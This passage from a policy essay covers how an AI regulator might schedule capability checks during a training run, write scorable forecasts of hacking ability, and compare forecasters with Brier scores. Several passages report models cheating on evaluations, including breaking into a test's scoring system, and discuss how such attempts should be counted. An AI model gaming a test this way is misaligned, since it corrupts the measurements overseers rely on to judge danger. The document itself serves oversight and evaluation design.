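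If the loss settles 0.2 per cent below the expected curve, the predicted hacking score rises by about 5 points, as calculated earlier. This raises the regulator's forecast from 68 to 73 per cent and the chance of crossing the danger line from 43 to 60 per cent. But even Marin's forecast was accurate only to within 0.2 per cent, so a deviation of this size could be ordinary error. It justifies questioning the developer and testing the model earlier, but only a larger deviation justifies stopping the training run.

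Tests on intermediate models are more direct. The developer saves copies of the model as it trains, and the regulator can have one tested. A copy taken straight from pre-training will fail most hacking tasks, so it first needs a short round of post-training. Every copy needs the same post-training, or the scores won't be comparable.

The training plan may also change. Anthropic delayed pre-training of its next model from November to January, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, and is assessing significant algorithmic advances for safety before using them in training. If an assessment kept an advance out of the run, a forecast that had counted on it would be too high. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August while it studied smaller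 ones. A regulator whose forecast included the large run would have needed a second forecast for the model without it.

### How often developers test

Developers can time the tests by effective compute. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template that companies can adapt, requires a full evaluation of any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated, and another evaluation every six months. Before each scale-up, the company must also argue in writing that the next round of training won't cross a dangerous threshold without the necessary safeguards, and a third party must approve the argument.

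The fourfold rule works badly for the invented run because it would require no test during post-training, where the disputed 8 points would come from. Counting from the predecessor's pre-training compute, and with no algorithmic gain, the run reaches a factor of four when pre-training is 60 per cent complete. With a threefold gain, it reaches four at 20 per cent and sixteen at 80 per cent. In both cases the run ends before it reaches the next multiple. The six-month rule doesn't help either, because the run lasts less than four months. METR wrote the template mainly for companies behind the frontier and warns that its measures for frontier models may be inadequate.

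Frontier developers' current policies rely more on dates and stages. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July, Anthropic promises to report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has analysed, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. This timetable depends on models already in use, not on how far a training run has got.

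Reporting on fixed dates becomes less protective if progress speeds up. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, so effective compute grows ninefold. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year. At a steady pace, the growth between reports six months apart would rise from threefold to ninefold.

In its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) also had difficulty keeping to its three-month evaluation interval. It finished one set of evaluations three days late and then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The old policy called for a sixfold scaling buffer, a margin between what the tests had covered and the dangerous level. Anthropic admitted that it could not confidently predict that margin with its techniques and had used rough predictions instead. It added that quantitative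 predictions "may become necessary".

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* supports more frequent tests because better reasoning methods let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. OpenAI explained in November that it now also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. A regulator could draw on all of these practices by testing at set points in the training run, at each change of stage, and at regular dates afterwards.

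### A schedule for the invented run

The regulator and the developer should agree before training starts on what would reopen the decision. Suppose they choose a revised chance of 60 per cent, which corresponds to an expected score of 73.

| Revision point | Evidence due | What reopens the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Final plan, expected loss curve, dated forecast | Compute more than 10% above the filing, or a new architecture, data mix or post-training method |
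| Day 13, 20% of pre-training | Loss so far, computing logs | Loss more than 0.2% below the expected curve |
| Day 39, 60% of pre-training | Loss, and scores of an intermediate model | Revised chance above 60% |
| Day 65, end of pre-training | Final loss, new scores, updated post-training plan | Revised chance above 60%, or a larger post-training stage |
| Day 76, a quarter of post-training | Gain in score at a low and a high token limit | Gain above 6.5 points |
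| Day 109, end of the run | Full test without safeguards | Score of 70% or more |
| Every three months, and after upgrades | The same test with newer tools | First score of 70% or more |

The 6.5-point figure comes from the regulator's post-training curve, which predicts a gain of 4 points by day 76 and 8 by the end. If the curve has the right shape and the model gains 6.5 points by day 76, the model will gain 13 in total and score 73.

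Revisions should also be able to relax the rules, because a schedule that could only tighten them would give developers a reason to hide good news as well as bad. If the chance fell below 10 per cent, the $100 million of stricter security considered earlier would no longer be worth its cost, and the developer could ask to drop whatever it had not yet paid for.

### Writing a forecast that can be scored

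"The model will probably be dangerous at hacking" can't be scored, because each side can decide afterwards what it meant. The invented forecast might instead read:

> If the developer completes the run as filed, the finished model will solve at least 70 per cent of the tasks in version 1 of the benchmark. Within 90 days of the end of training, the regulator will test a copy of the model without safeguards, using agent software fixed in advance and allowing ten attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. An attempt that succeeds by cheating counts as a failure. The forecast probability is 43 per cent.

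Two cases from 2026 show why a forecast needs so much detail. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. On 3 September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard test software, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. A forecast of more than 70 per cent would have been wrong by the first score and right by the second.

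The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair basis for comparing models. A regulator worried about misuse may care more about the higher one, since attackers will use whatever software works best. The regulator can forecast both, as long as it says beforehand which figure it will use to decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold.

The other case is METR's June estimate of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gave 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model had cheated, and it did not consider the figures robust. A forecast that the horizon would exceed 24 hours could therefore have been right or wrong because of how METR counted those attempts, regardless of compute or data.

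Cheating is hard to score in a hacking test because a model that breaks into the scoring system hasn't done the task but has shown some skill at hacking. The simplest solution is to count the attempt as a failure when scoring the forecast and report it separately as evidence of danger.

Costa treats a score as the product of a particular model, benchmark version, test procedure, computing budget, judge and date. The judge matters because AI models now grade many tests, and replacing the grader can change the scores of identical answers. A new version of a benchmark can also widen the gaps between systems' scores. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured with both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of its time-horizon tests. A system with twice another's horizon on version 1.0 had about 2.3 times its horizon on version 1.1, with a plausible range from just over 2 to 2.6. No fixed adjustment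 would convert one set of results into the other. The regulator should keep a working copy of the benchmark version named in its forecast, even after everyone else has switched to a newer one.

A developer's announcement is a poor substitute for a test result when scoring a forecast. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule that out. On 7 August it determined that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. *Path to Astra* reports that by 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI believed that Astra met the threshold. A forecast that Astra would be Critical by the end of August could therefore be scored as correct based on the August statement or incorrect based on the September one.

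The 90 days in the invented forecast run from the end of training. If the forecast had to resolve by a fixed date, such as 31 March, a two-month delay to the run could turn it into a "no" without any change in the model. The forecast still needs a cut-off, because without one, a prediction that a model would cross the line could never be shown to be wrong. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on ability, since better tools and techniques may bring out more later.

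### The Brier score

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Scores range from 0, the best, for a forecaster who was certain and right, to 1 for one who was certain and wrong.

| Outcome | Regulator's forecast of 43% | Developer's forecast of 20% |
|---|---|---|
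| Model crosses the line | (0.43 − 1)² = 0.325 | (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64 |
| Model stays below it | (0.43 − 0)² = 0.185 | (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04 |

One side will score better whichever way the model turns out, but a single result is weak evidence of whose method is better. Even if the developer's forecast of 20 per cent is exactly right, the developer will score worse than the regulator one time in five.

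Over many forecasts, the score rewards honesty. If the true chance is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term on the right is due to luck, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the penalty for being wrong about the chance, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. If the true chance is 43 per cent, the regulator's expected score is 0.245 and the developer's is 0.298. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25, so even a perfect forecast of 43 per cent does only slightly better on average.

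This also means that scores from different plans aren't directly comparable. A regulator that mostly reviewed harmless models could forecast 2 per cent each time and get an average score of about 0.02. Abaluck adjusts each question's score for its difficulty to correct for this. To compare the regulator with the developer, it is enough to use their scores on the same plans.

### How many forecasts a fair comparison needs

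Suppose the true chance is 43 per cent for every plan, and the regulator always forecasts 43 per cent while the developer always forecasts 20. The regulator's forecasts are better, but how long would it take to notice?

For each plan, subtract the regulator's score from the developer's. The difference is +0.315 if the model crosses the line and −0.145 if it doesn't. On average it is

0.43 × 0.315 − 0.57 × 0.145 ≈ 0.053,

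which is also (0.43 − 0.20)², the penalty for the developer's error.

The difference varies a lot from plan to plan. Its two possible values are 0.46 apart, so its standard deviation is

0.46 × √(0.43 × 0.57) ≈ 0.228.

After *n* independent plans, the average difference has a standard error of 0.228/√*n*. A common rough test asks for a gap of at least two standard errors. The expected gap reaches that when

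0.053 = 2 × 0.228 / √*n*,

so √*n* is about 8.6 and *n* about 74.

If one developer filed two plans a year, collecting 74 forecasts would take 37 years. With the eight developers assumed earlier, it would take almost five years, and the regulator would probably have changed its method several times by then. After one year, with 16 plans, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that the developers' forecasts had the better average score even though they were worse.

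Even 74 forecasts is an optimistic figure, because with that many the observed gap has only about an even chance of reaching two standard errors. An 80 per cent chance would require about 150. The two sides will also seldom disagree by as much as 23 points. If the developer said 33 per cent instead of 20, the calculation that gave 74 would give about 390 forecasts, or more than 24 years of plans from all eight developers.

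### Getting more from each run

A yes-or-no outcome discards information, because a model that scores 71 and one that scores 95 both count as crossing the line. The regulator can instead square the difference between the actual score and each side's expected score, which was 68 for the regulator and 60 for the developer. If real scores average 68 with a standard deviation of 12, the regulator's expected advantage reaches two standard errors after 36 runs, about half as many as with yes-or-no outcomes. The regulator already has the scores, so this requires no extra testing.

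Another remedy, which Abaluck's proposal also relies on, is to forecast many test results for each run. With ten tests per run, 16 runs a year would give 160 results. But if the developer's new method works better than expected, the model will probably beat the forecast on most of the ten tests. Counting those results separately would exaggerate the evidence, because they would have the same cause.

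A standard formula corrects for this. If *m* results from one run have an average correlation of *r*, they are worth about

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent results. Ten tests with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8, and a thousand would be worth barely 2. The 74 forecasts would then take about 41 runs, or two and a half years of plans from all eight developers. The correlation is an assumption, and a regulator would have to estimate it from its own records. Tests of very different abilities, such as hacking and laboratory biology, should share less than ten versions of a hacking test.

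Costa's audit found the same weakness in the public evidence on AI progress. Of its 71 quantitative results, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme, and because these share tasks and methods, they can also share errors. Abaluck computed error ranges for a comparison of forecasters by resampling whole rounds of questions, then the questions within each round. A regulator could resample training runs and then the tests within each run, so that the error range for a year with 300 test results from three runs would reflect the small number of runs.

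The regulator has to choose the tests before training, or either side could later pick the ones it did well on. If the regulator employs several forecasters, it should also be wary of the best record, which in a small sample probably reflects luck as well as skill. Abaluck avoids this problem by choosing the best forecaster from earlier rounds and measuring that forecaster's performance in the next round.

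Some forecast errors come from the developer's plan rather than the regulator's method. If the developer used 20 per cent more pre-training compute than it filed, the score forecast in the invented example would have been almost 3 points too low for that reason alone. The regulator can rerun its original formula with the compute actually used and score both versions. The original forecast's score measures how useful it was for the decision, and the rerun's score measures how good the method is.

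### When the safeguards work

Suppose the regulator forecasts a 43 per cent chance that a model will have a dangerous capability, requires stricter security and safeguards, and nobody uses the model in an attack. The developer may call the forecast a false alarm, although the safeguards may have prevented an attack. If the regulator scored its forecasts by the harm that followed, more effective safeguards would make its record look worse.

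The forecast should therefore concern what the model can do, and the test should use a copy without safeguards, in a sealed environment. If that copy solves 74 per cent of the tasks, the model crossed the threshold and the regulator's forecast scores 0.325, whether or not an attack occurred. A separate forecast covers how well the safeguards work, and it has its own test, in which skilled people try to get the protected model to do the same tasks.

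This doesn't work if the developer responds by changing the training itself. For example, it might remove hacking tasks from post-training, and the finished model might then score 55 per cent. The original forecast was conditional on the run as filed, which never took place, so the regulator should void that forecast and score a new one for the amended plan.

Voided forecasts still distort the record, because they won't be a random selection. Developers will mostly change, delay or abandon the plans with the highest forecasts, since those cause them the most trouble. The regulator could end up with a good record on plans it rated at 5 or 10 per cent and almost no record on plans it rated at 60, where errors matter most. It can partly fill the gap by testing its method on training runs that finished before the scheme began, when no forecast had influenced what the developer did. It should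 also publish the number of voided forecasts at each level of probability, so that readers don't assume a good record on low forecasts also applies to high ones.
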